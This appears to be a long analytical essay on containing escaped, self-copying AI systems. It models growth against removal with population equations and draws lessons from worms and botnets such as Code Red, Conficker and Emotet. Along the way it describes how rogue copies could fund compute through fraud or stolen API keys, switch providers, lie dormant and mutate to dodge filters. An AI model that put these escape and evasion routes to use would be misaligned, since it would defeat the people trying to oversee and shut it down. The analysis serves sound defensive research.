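An AI with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a "rogue replication" scenario that included agents acquiring their own resources. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how such an agent could sustain itself. The agent would earn enough online to cover its computing costs and save the surplus until it could rent another machine for a copy.

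Renting one A100, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, at the prices Air and colleagues give. If a copy pays $36 a day in rent and earns $50, it has $14 a day left over and needs 18 days to save the first week's rent for a second machine. If it earned $500 a day, it would need about 13 hours. Copying the files takes an hour or less, so income limits how fast an AI that pays for its own machines can spread.

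An escaped AI may not earn much more from honest work than it pays to rent computers. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and offer the same services, and this competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the model. Fraud and theft are less exposed to this competition, so they are the more likely source of money for rapid growth.

A more capable model might earn more, but it also costs more to run. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, they take up 500 gigabytes and need a server with about eight 80-gigabyte chips. Air and colleagues' figures imply a price of $2.50 to $4 an hour for each H100, a newer data-centre chip. Running one copy on eight H100s would therefore cost roughly $480 to $770 a day. The copy would have to earn 16 to 20 times as much as the small model to pay for its server.

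The AI also has to get paid and open an account. The identity check that every model failed in RepliBench is an obstacle to using banks, though AISI expected better image generation to help models pass it. With cryptocurrency, the AI can avoid banks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is almost the same as being able to acquire resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. But the company that owns a rented machine can still close the AI's account.

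Thieves can use a lot of stolen credit before anyone cuts it off. According to GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000*, a security company's summary of an incident at METR itself, attackers used a stolen key to a commercial AI service for about three weeks and ran up roughly $600,000 worth of use. The same amount in cash would have rented between 600 and 1,200 A100s for that period. However, the key only gave access to someone else's model, so an AI could not have used it to rent machines for its own weights.

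### Copying the instructions without the weights

An agent could use a key like that to spread without copying any weights. Two agents that use the same model differ mostly in their instructions, goals and notes on earlier work, which are all text. OpenClaw, an agent program that Liu and colleagues studied, keeps its core instructions in a file named SOUL. A megabyte of such files takes a fraction of a second to send, and the weights of Qwen3.6-27B are about 54,000 times larger. The new machine needs access to a company's model but no special chips.

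When the Claude and GPT agents in Zhang and colleagues' cluster multiplied, each new copy was another instance of the agent's service, while the model stayed on its developer's servers. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which a piece of text spread through AI email assistants by getting each one to pass it on. Their own program did not use stolen keys to commercial models, but they warn that a later program could.

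These copies can multiply much faster than full ones, but the model provider can stop them. Such an agent has to send a request to the provider's servers for every decision it makes. The provider can refuse the requests, cancel the key or withdraw the model without finding the machines the agents run on. Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models for this reason. They point out that if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its models, an agent that relied on it would stop, along with its replica.

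But the provider can cancel a key only if it knows that someone is misusing it, and at METR the misuse went on for about three weeks. An agent could also hold keys to several companies' models and switch when one cut it off, although instructions written for one model might work less well on another. All of those companies would then have to cut it off to stop it. If the agent rented its own chips and ran an open-weight model on them, it would no longer need the companies' models, so cutting off its access would not stop it.

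## The arithmetic of growth against removal

A few equations describe how copying and removal change the number of escaped AIs. Biologists use the same equations for bacteria, and epidemiologists use them for infections. Nobody has yet had to remove a population of escaped AIs, so the removal rates below are invented and the calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### When removal keeps pace with the population

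Suppose that N copies are running and that each makes b new copies an hour on average. The pursuers remove any given copy at a rate of d per hour. The population then changes at a rate of

dN/dt = (b − d)N

Suppose each copy makes b new copies per hour, and pursuers remove copies at a rate of d per copy per hour. If b is larger than d, the population grows exponentially, and if d is larger, it shrinks exponentially. A copy survives for 1/d hours on average, so it makes an average of b/d new copies before the pursuers remove it. This ratio is the reproduction number, and containment means keeping it below one.

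For a population that doubles every hour, b is ln 2, or about 0.69. To contain a population, pursuers must remove half of the existing copies in less time than the population would take to double without any removals. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If pursuers took a median of ten days to remove each copy, they could contain only a population that needed more than ten days to double.

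*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) expresses the same balance in terms of attempts. In the time one attempt takes, each copy succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ copies on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its copies. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. If the AI loses 10 per cent of its copies in that time and each success adds one, it needs a success rate above 10 per cent. Some losses may occur without a pursuer, because copies also drop out when their money runs out or a stolen password expires.

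As long as the removal rate d stays above the copying rate b, a head start delays the AI's removal but doesn't prevent it. Clearing all the copies takes about ln(N)/(d − b), where N is the number of copies when removal begins. Suppose the copies double every three days before removal begins, so b is 0.23 a day, and pursuers then remove them at a rate of 0.5 a day. Clearing a thousand copies takes about 26 days, and clearing a million takes about 51. A single copy grows to a thousand in 30 days and to a million in 60, so doubling the head start roughly doubles the clearing time.

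The formula gives the time when the expected number of copies falls to one. By then, the pursuers in the thousand-copy example have only a 58 per cent chance of having removed every copy. For a 95 per cent chance, they have to continue for about 34 days.

Clearing every copy takes far longer if removal only just exceeds growth. *The critical domain size of stochastic population models*, a paper on ecology, gives the clearing time in generations as −ln(N)/ln(B), where N is the starting number of individuals and B is the average number of successors each one leaves. For a thousand copies, the formula gives 10 generations if B is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 687 if it is 0.99. *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* finds that the average time to extinction grows without limit as the two rates approach each other.

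### When pursuers can remove only so many copies an hour

A constant d assumes that the pursuers' work expands with the population, so that a thousand times as many copies means a thousand times as many removals an hour. Software that scans every machine automatically might manage this. A team that has to trace each copy and get the machine's owner to act could not. If the pursuers can remove at most K copies an hour, the equation becomes

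dN/dt = bN − K

and the pursuers win only if they start before the population reaches K/b. With hourly doubling and a capacity of 1,000 removals an hour, the limit is about 1,440 copies. A single copy grows to that number in about 10.5 hours. Pursuers who start at 1,400 copies clear them all in about five hours. If they start at 1,500, they face about 60,000 copies ten hours later, despite removing 1,000 an hour throughout.

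When the population grows this fast, adding removal capacity gives the pursuers little extra time. Ten times as many removals an hour raises the limit to about 14,400 copies, but the population reaches that only 3.3 hours after it would have reached the original limit. Slowing the copying helps much more. Doubling capacity gives the pursuers 11.5 hours in which to start, while halving b, so that the population doubles every two hours, gives them 23.

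When an AI copies itself slowly, even a modest capacity to remove copies is useful. Pursuers who can remove only ten copies a day can eliminate a population that doubles every three days if they start before it reaches 43 copies, which takes about 16 days from a single copy. If they could remove 1,000 copies an hour, they would have about 50 days to start.

Epidemiologists met the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services could test and trace only a limited number of people a day. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2021) simulated an outbreak among ten million people with a limit of 1,000 tests a day. Testing and quarantine stopped the outbreak if each infected person would otherwise have infected fewer than about 2.5 others. Just above that number, about half the population eventually caught the disease. This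 jump remained with ten times as many tests, but without any testing, the size of the outbreak changed gradually with the reproduction number.

The simulated outbreak also sped up once it had used up the daily tests. Growth speeds up in the equation for copies too, because the growth rate per copy is b − K/N, and a fixed K matters less as N rises. With hourly doubling and 1,000 removals an hour, a population of 2,000 copies takes about 3.6 hours to double at its current rate. At 10,000 copies, the doubling time falls to about 70 minutes.

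Pursuers may not notice that they are losing. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) models a stable outbreak in Germany, then raises the reproduction number among undetected cases from 1.8 to 2.0, slightly above what the tracers can handle. Cases rise slowly at first, and steep growth begins only after about 100 days. In another run, 4,000 hidden infections arrive almost at once. Tracers regain control if they can handle 718 cases a day, but not if they can handle only 470.

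Pursuers who start too late can still recover if they can slow the copying for long enough. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, the number doubles every hour, and the pursuers can remove 1,000 an hour. If something stopped all copying for 8.6 hours, they could bring the number below 1,440, the limit above which copying outpaces removal, and then remove the rest. Halving the rate of copying would not be enough, because it would raise that limit only to about 2,900. They would have to cut the rate by more than 86 per cent. Scarselli and colleagues found a similar threshold for lockdowns. Starting from 10,000 infections, a 30-day lockdown brought the outbreak back within the testing limit if it was strict enough, but failed if it was slightly too weak.

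The pursuers' capacity may also grow, particularly if they use AI agents that they can copy. If capacity starts at K and grows at a rate g, the limit becomes K/(b − g). If the copies double every hour and capacity doubles every two hours, the limit is only twice as high, which gives the pursuers one extra hour. If capacity grows at least as fast as the copies, the pursuers eventually win from any starting point, unless they run out of computers or access first. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* applies this idea to patches for security flaws. Computers pass the patches to one another, so protection spreads the way a worm does.

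### From success rates to doubling times

The Palisade tests give a rough idea of how large b might be. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and always has a target as easy as those in the tests. If a proportion p of the attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1 + p every hour. The table shows the results for three of the measured success rates, starting from one copy. The last column gives the share of copies that pursuers would have to remove every hour to stop the growth.

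| Success rate | Doubling time | Copies after one day | Time to a million copies | Hourly removal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11.9 hours | 4 | 9.9 days | 6% |
| 33% | 2.4 hours | 940 | 2 days | 25% |
| 81% | 1.2 hours | 1.5 million | 23 hours | 45% |

The bottom row shows what might happen if an open-weight model became as good at copying itself as Claude Opus 4.6 was at installing Qwen3.5-122B. Palisade did not test any such system. Opus 4.6 achieved the 81 per cent rate, but the Qwen copies it installed would then have multiplied at Qwen's much lower rate. The middle row is closer to a real case, because Qwen3.6-27B was copying itself.

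The 6 per cent rate is also uncertain. In 32 of the runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the agent had to start the next attack from the new copy without help from the researchers' software, and only two of those runs produced a working copy. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent, which would put the doubling time between about 35 hours and a little under four hours.

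Even at 6 per cent, one copy would become about 1.2 million in ten days. An escaped AI probably wouldn't find that many data-centre machines as easy to enter as Palisade's targets, so a shortage of usable machines would probably stop the growth before then.

### Removing machines instead of copies

The usual way to include a limited supply is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/M)

where M is the carrying capacity, the largest number of copies that the available machines can support. Growth is almost exponential while N is small, then slows as more attempts hit machines that already hold a copy, and stops at M. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, review work that fitted this curve to Code Red, a computer worm of 2001. The fit treated the number of vulnerable machines as constant, although owners were patching some of them.

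If pursuers also remove copies at the rate d, the population settles at M(1 − d/b). Suppose there are 10,000 usable machines, the copies double every hour when machines are plentiful, and d is a tenth of b. The population settles at 9,000. If the pursuers then remove 90 per cent of the copies in a single operation but leave the machines open to attack, the remaining 900 grow back to 8,100 in about seven hours.

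Suppose the pursuers instead secure 90 per cent of the machines, so that no copy can return to them. The carrying capacity falls to 1,000, and the population settles at 900. The Code Red worm shows the difference between removing copies and securing machines. It existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the machine removed it, but it could return minutes later unless the machine was patched.

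Securing machines can also slow the copying itself. An AI that searches at random has to try more machines to find a usable one, so b falls along with M. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a study of ransomware, gives the rule of thumb that if defenders protect a share p of the machines, the reproduction number falls from R₀ to about R₀(1 − p). To bring it down to one, they have to protect a share of 1 − 1/R₀. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for vaccination. In the example above, R₀ is 10, so securing more than 90 per cent of the machines would make the population die out. If R₀ were 2, securing more than half would be enough. An AI that worked from a ready-made list of vulnerable machines would have fewer machines to use, but its copying would not slow until the list ran short.

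If the supply of machines is limited, pursuers with a fixed removal capacity may also win however late they start. Logistic growth is fastest when half the machines hold copies, at bM/4 copies an hour. Pursuers who can remove more than that will win from any starting point. With 10,000 machines and hourly doubling, they would need to remove about 1,730 copies an hour. If they can remove only 1,000, they could also secure 42 per cent of the machines, which would lower peak growth to about 1,000.

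EleutherAI, an AI research group, also found that slowing growth first can be worthwhile. Its *dynamical models of ai governability* covers uncooperative AI among the systems developers use to build new AI, not escaped copies. In that model, making uncooperative systems about 30 per cent worse at propagating themselves achieved roughly as much as making detection and repair three to six times more effective.

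But a patched machine may not stay secure against an AI. Older worms relied on a fixed set of flaws, and closing those flaws was enough to stop them. Guan and colleagues found that their AI-driven program could switch to another weakness. It also read public warnings and used them to exploit three flaws published after its model's training data ended. A machine leaves M for good only if its owner disconnects it or closes every way in that the AI can find. The share p in the rule of thumb is then much smaller than the share of machines with the latest patch.

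The formulas also treat all machines as equally important. In company networks, a few machines that manage logins, software updates or backups give access to many others, and *Bending the Curve* advises protecting those first. For copies that need their own chips, the few machines with suitable chips may matter more than all the rest.

### When copies help one another

So far, each copy's chance of success has not depended on how many others there were. Crawley and Tanaka also consider copies that work together. A larger group can try more routes into a target and share what it learns, so they assume that every doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion. They call the strength of this effect β. A small population then dies out while a large one of the same kind grows, which ecologists call the strong Allee effect.

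The critical population size is

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a group of N_ref copies, and p_crit is the rate needed to balance the losses. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10 per cent of the time but would need to exceed 20 per cent to grow in number. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its value. Even so, a population of more than 463 would grow, although the laboratory saw only decline in its group of 16.

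The exact threshold is not a reliable estimate, because Crawley and Tanaka chose the value of β for illustration. Halving β would raise the threshold to about 13,400 copies, and doubling it would lower the threshold to 86. Other researchers have found that success on software tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents, but nobody has measured the effect for copying. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but that its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

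If copies depend on one another, a head start can decide the outcome even when removal keeps pace with the population. A pursuit that would have succeeded against 400 copies could fail against 500. The threshold also helps the pursuers later, because they do not have to find every copy. Once they push the number well below it, the rest should dwindle under the same pressure. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. If it is easier, losses also rise with N, and the advantage of numbers may disappear.

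### The last copies

Even a very good search may miss a few copies. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and a search finds each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average it misses ten, and if the population doubles every hour, those ten become 1,000 again in less than seven hours. For a 95 per cent chance of finding all 1,000, the probability of missing any given copy would have to be no more than about 1 in 19,500.

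A second, equally good search raises the chance of finding every copy to about 90 per cent if its misses are independent of the first search's and no copying happens in between. But the misses may well not be independent. A copy that escaped the first search because it was on a network the pursuers could not inspect will probably escape the second for the same reason.

A few survivors may also die out by luck, even if growth exceeds removal, because the pursuers may happen to catch each of them before it copies itself. For n copies with b greater than d, the chance that the whole population eventually dies out is

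(d/b)ⁿ

and if b is no greater than d, extinction is certain, as *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* sets out. If the copies multiply twice as fast as the pursuers remove them, a single copy dies out half the time, but ten copies do so only about once in a thousand. If d is 90 per cent of b, ten copies die out about 35 per cent of the time and 100 copies almost never. Luck therefore helps the pursuers mainly in the first hours of an escape and after a nearly complete search. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* puts the population size above which extinction by chance is extremely unlikely at roughly 1,000.

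When removal exceeds growth, most lines of descent end quickly, but a few last much longer. *The Branching Process* gives an example in which an individual leaves no successor half the time, one successor 30 per cent of the time and two 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.7. A line that starts from one individual has an 87 per cent chance of dying out within four generations and lasts 2.4 generations on average. A thousand such lines would take about 19 generations to fall to a single survivor. The pursuers cannot stop until the longest-lived line has died out, and they cannot tell in advance which one it will be.

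Vegvari and colleagues warn that the reproduction number becomes unreliable when few cases remain, because chance has a large effect and the cases may be in unusual places. They suggest treating the remaining cases as separate local outbreaks. Pursuers who measured an average reproduction number below one across all known copies would still know little about a group on a network they had not searched.

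Dormant copies make it harder to know when to stop, because pursuers can hardly detect them and their d may be close to zero. Suppose ten dormant copies survive a successful clearing, and each starts up at a random time, after 90 days on average. The first would start after about nine days and the last after about nine months. To be 95 per cent sure that all ten had started, the pursuers would have to wait about 16 months. In the meantime, they would have to keep their removal rate above b, even during long periods when they found nothing.

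New releases have a similar effect. If people or other AIs start Φ new copies a day, and removal exceeds growth, the population settles at Φ/(d − b) instead of falling to zero. With the three-day doubling time and a removal rate of 0.5 a day, one new release a day keeps about four copies running indefinitely. For an open-weight model, new releases may never stop. Contreras and colleagues found the same effect in epidemics. When infections kept arriving from abroad, eradication was impossible, and the best possible result was a stable number of cases.

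If removal capacity is fixed, keeping Φ low matters even more. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* considers 100 tracing teams that each need two days per case, so they can handle 50 cases a day. If the teams can stop every outbreak they have time for, keeping new arrivals below 50 a day can prevent an epidemic. If some outbreaks get past them even when they have time, reducing arrivals only delays the epidemic.

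A flaw that all the copies share can greatly improve the pursuers' odds. The calculation with 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ assumes that the pursuers have to succeed a thousand separate times, but if the copies are identical, they all have the same weaknesses. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a weakness the pursuers can exploit remotely exists and that they find it, their chance of removing every running copy is at least 20 per cent, thousands of times better than with separate searches. Turchin's hidden off-switch is a shared weakness of this kind, built in deliberately.

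A shared flaw can also slow the spread without any action by the pursuers. In the first version of Code Red, every copy generated the same lists of addresses to attack, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier ones had already tried. Serazzi and Zanero note that the worm therefore spread only linearly. A second version, with properly randomised lists, infected about 359,000 machines in 14 hours. Copies of an AI could lose their shared flaws by altering themselves, and some would then be harder to remove than others.

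### The assumptions that decide the result

When copies double in hours, the most important assumption is whether removal can grow with the population. A late start only prolongs the pursuit if removal can keep growing, but a delay of even a few hours can make containment fail if it cannot. When copies double in days, a fixed removal capacity may be enough, and the outcome depends more on dormant copies, new releases and places the pursuers cannot reach.

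Such places can exist even when the average removal rate is high. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and their number would double every three days if none were removed. The removal rate is 1 per copy per day for 900 of them, but only 0.1 for the other 100, which are in a country that cooperates poorly. The average removal rate is about four times the growth rate, and after three days fewer than 240 copies remain. But if the copies in that country spread only to other machines there, their number keeps growing and reaches about 5,100 after 30 days. If copies instead spread at random over all machines, with the same removal rates, nine in ten new copies land where the rate is 1. The reproduction number is then 0.44, and the whole population dies out.

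Growth also depends on how much the time between copies varies. If every copy makes exactly one new copy each hour, one becomes 1,024 in ten hours. If each makes one an hour on average but at random times, the expected number is about 22,000, because copies made early start making their own copies sooner. Vegvari and colleagues note that early epidemics typically grow faster than a fixed average generation time would suggest, for the same reason. A laboratory that reports only an average time per copy therefore leaves the pursuers' deadline uncertain by several hours.

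Of these quantities, researchers have measured only the success rate and the time per attempt, and only against undefended machines. They have not measured the number of usable machines, the benefit copies get from working together, or the rate at which people could remove copies. The removal rate is the hardest to estimate in a laboratory, because it depends on how soon people notice the copies and who has the power to switch them off.

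## What computer worms and botnets show

The best record of how fast people can find and remove copies of a program comes from computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. Some worms also link the infected machines into a botnet, a group of computers controlled by whoever controls the worm. In the large outbreaks of the 2000s, the worm was always spreading before people began to respond, and clean-up took anywhere from weeks to years.

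### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software for which Microsoft had published a patch on 26 June 2001. More than three weeks later, on 19 July, the fast version of the worm infected some 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. At its peak it was infecting over 2,000 machines a minute, according to *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown. The outbreak stopped at midnight without its pursuers ending it, because the worm's author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website on the 20th and to start spreading again the next month.

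The owners of the infected machines had 12 days to install the patch before the worm's expected return, which the news covered heavily. Moore and colleagues checked a random 10,000 of the machines each day for the patch. In the last week of July, the patched share grew by only about 1.5 per cent a day. It stood at 32 per cent when the worm resumed on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines in a day. The patched share climbed to 64 per cent only after that. By mid-August, owners in the United Kingdom had patched 66 per cent of their infected machines, compared with 13 per cent in China.

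Many owners probably didn't know their machines were infected. The number of active infections rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggests that many of the machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Infected machines were also hard to count. In the first half of August, the worm was active at two million network addresses, but never at more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes, because many internet providers regularly give the same machine a new address. Counting the copies of an escaped AI by address could overstate their number in the same way.

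The Slammer worm spread too fast in January 2003 for people to respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. In their fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), they estimate that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines overall. A patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for about six months. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

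Network operators began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour. The worm was unusually easy to filter because almost no legitimate traffic looked like it. The filters relieved the congestion, but the worm had already finished spreading. Moore and colleagues add that if the worm had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

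### How fast a response has to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm similar to Code Red to estimate how quickly defenders would have had to act to contain it. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95 per cent certainty, the worm had reached no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

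One study compared two defences against worms. With address blocking, defenders keep a list of infected machines, and everyone else ignores traffic from them. With content filtering, defenders block any message containing the worm's recognisable code, whoever sends it. If every machine took part, address blocking worked when defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Content filtering worked when it began within two hours of the start of the outbreak.

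The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's rate of spread. Early in the outbreak, one infected machine infects others at a rate of

10 × 360,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.00084 per second

which is one every 20 minutes. If defenders block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so the reproduction number stays below one. If they are slower, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine, even though they go on blocking. Content filtering allows more time because a single description of the worm stops all the copies at once.

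The simulated worm spread faster than the real Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, each infected machine infects another about every 53 minutes, so defenders using address blocking would have had most of an hour to react. But later worms could be much faster than Code Red. To hold a worm that tried 100 addresses a second to 10 per cent of the machines, defenders had to react within three minutes with address blocking or 18 minutes with content filtering.

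Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone took part, and used a map of the internet's connections in July 2001. When 75 per cent of customer networks began filtering their traffic after two hours, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the machines. Filtering by just the 40 best-connected networks, mostly large internet providers, held it below 5 per cent, because so much traffic passes through them. Even filtering by the top 100, which covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines, could not hold the faster worm below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted, because it could still spread through the few open routes.

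The deadlines for containing an escaped AI would be much longer than 20 minutes. At the rate Qwen3.6-27B achieved in Palisade's tests, a copy needs roughly 1.5 to 3 hours to make another, so pursuers who shut copies down one at a time would have about that long to find each one. If the population doubled every three days, they would have a little over four days. Both limits are still shorter than the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion. Containment would also still need wide coverage, since a few hosting companies that took no part could keep the population going.

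### Conficker and an author who fought back

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the number of machines trying to break into a monitoring network at the research institute SRI International rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour. The number doubled at least every three hours, which is close to the 2.4 hours calculated earlier for an AI that succeeds in a third of its hourly attempts. Estimates of the worm's peak size range from 5 million to 15 million machines.

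Each day, machines infected with the Conficker worm checked a new list of 250 internet domain names for instructions. The worm's author, possibly a group, had to register only one of those names to send orders, while the pursuers had to block all 250. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and in early 2009 the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of software companies, domain registries and academics, began registering the names before the author could.

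The group announced itself on 12 February. Four days later, researchers found a new version that could receive updates without using the names. Another version appeared within weeks. Starting on 1 April, it would choose from 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, most of them run by individual countries. Its copies could also pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of more than 100 countries, and most of them agreed. But on 10 and 17 March its members failed to register some names they should have, and more machines upgraded to the new version. In all, the author upgraded nearly a million machines.

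Members of the Conficker Working Group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping Conficker's author from controlling the botnet, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. In an earlier campaign against a botnet called Srizbi, the security company FireEye registered the botnet's domain names for about two weeks, but it could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. The Conficker group persuaded ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, to waive its fees.

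Cutting the worm off from its author did not stop it from copying itself. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied 62 countries using records of infected machines that contacted the captured domain names. In a typical country, infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after the group started work. They then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak. At that rate of decline, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

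Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in the several countries that had set up national centres to warn owners and help them clean their computers. They suggest that internet providers may have thought the worm too harmless, now that nobody controlled it, to justify the cost of contacting customers. If so, the providers were probably wrong, because the infected machines were open to other attacks. Between 6 and 15 per cent of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, GameOver Zeus, also had Conficker, depending on how the researchers matched them. Providers might also do little about an escaped AI that did no obvious damage.

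### Emotet and the limits of a takedown

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments that people opened, then moved through the victim's network. Its operators sold access to the infected machines to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports more than 1.6 million infected computers. Police also replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with files that would stop infected machines from communicating with the botnet, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. Police could reach all these machines at once because the machines were already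 contacting Emotet's servers for instructions.

At the time of the Emotet takedown, Lyngaas, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, quoted John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, who thought success depended more on arresting the main operators than on seizing their equipment. Ukrainian police had raided an apartment, but some of the people behind Emotet remained free. Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown. TrickBot, a botnet that had itself survived operations by Microsoft and US Cyber Command, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines it had already infected.

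In 2023, authorities went further against Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers. They deleted the malware from victims' machines and seized over $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. But criminals still control huge numbers of machines. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada took down the infrastructure of four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, as Tsvetkova (2026) reported in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*. Most were connected appliances such as webcams and video recorders. Few of these could run a useful AI model, since Zhou and Freeman needed fifteen TV boxes for one very slow copy, but the case shows that intruders can control millions of neglected devices at once.

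### Welchia, the worm sent to remove a worm

A removal program that copies itself could, in principle, spread as fast as the worm it is meant to remove. Somebody released one, called Welchia, in August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch. Its author had set it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

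Welchia produced so much traffic while searching for machines to fix that it nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had spent weeks testing the patch and was about to install it. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, the Navy had not had a Blaster infection, and Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported slowdowns at several other companies. The Navy told IT World Canada that the worm had affected only its unclassified network and that earlier statements about taking the network offline were inaccurate.

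In a message to a security mailing list, *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), the worm researcher Nicholas Weaver called the episode "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That may go too far, since a more careful author could have made Welchia search more slowly. But a slower search would also have given Blaster more time to spread, and anyone who sent AI systems to hunt escaped copies would face the same trade-off.

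### Why an AI copy should be easier to catch

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 gigabytes, about 140 million times as much. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, an infected machine could send out Slammer about 30,000 times a second, but it would need more than an hour to send the model once. Slammer spread too fast for human responders to help stop it, but they could help pursue copies of a model this large.

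The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread even more slowly, taking five days to reach half the network. If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every 30 hours, nearly 50 times as long as Code Red took.

A running copy of a capable AI is also hard to overlook. Conficker avoided notice partly by using little of a computer's processing power and bandwidth, so owners had few reasons to investigate. A capable model takes up most of a data-centre chip's memory, and the chip draws far more power when the model is working than when the chip is idle. The chip's owner also loses rental income while an intruder is using the chip.

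Capable copies of an escaped AI would probably not persist for years as Conficker did. Most of the machines infected with Conficker were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, and few home computers of that kind could run a large model. A small, weak model could last longer because it could spread across household devices, the sort of machines that owners took years to clean of Conficker, though it would also be less able to do harm.

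### Why an AI could be harder to stop

Code Red, Slammer and Conficker all exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and owners who installed the patch in time were safe from infection by that route. Owners would have to install many patches quickly to protect against an AI that can switch to another flaw, as Guan and colleagues' program did. With Code Red, they were slow to install even one patch that was in the news.

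Content filtering also weakens if the copies differ. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues note that a worm that constantly changes its form could require a separate description for every infected machine. Filtering would then be no better than address blocking, and in their simulation the time available to respond would fall from two hours to 20 minutes. According to Eurojust, the malware Emotet changed its code each time it ran, which made it harder for antivirus software to recognise. An AI could also change how it behaves, so a description based on behaviour might go out of date too.

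Most worms could not correct their own mistakes. Slammer's author made errors in the part of the program that chose addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, and the worm spread with those errors intact. Conficker adapted only because whoever was behind it followed what the pursuers were doing and wrote new versions. Capturing the domain names was so effective because it cut the link the author needed to get those versions to the infected machines.

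Defenders could not disable a complete AI copy by cutting its link to a command server, because the model that makes its decisions is on the same machine. The copy could also change its methods without waiting for an update. Seizing command servers would still work against copies that depended on a shared server or on a company's model, but not against copies that ran on their own. Arrests would help if a criminal had released the AI and was still supporting it, but there would be nobody to arrest if it had escaped by itself.

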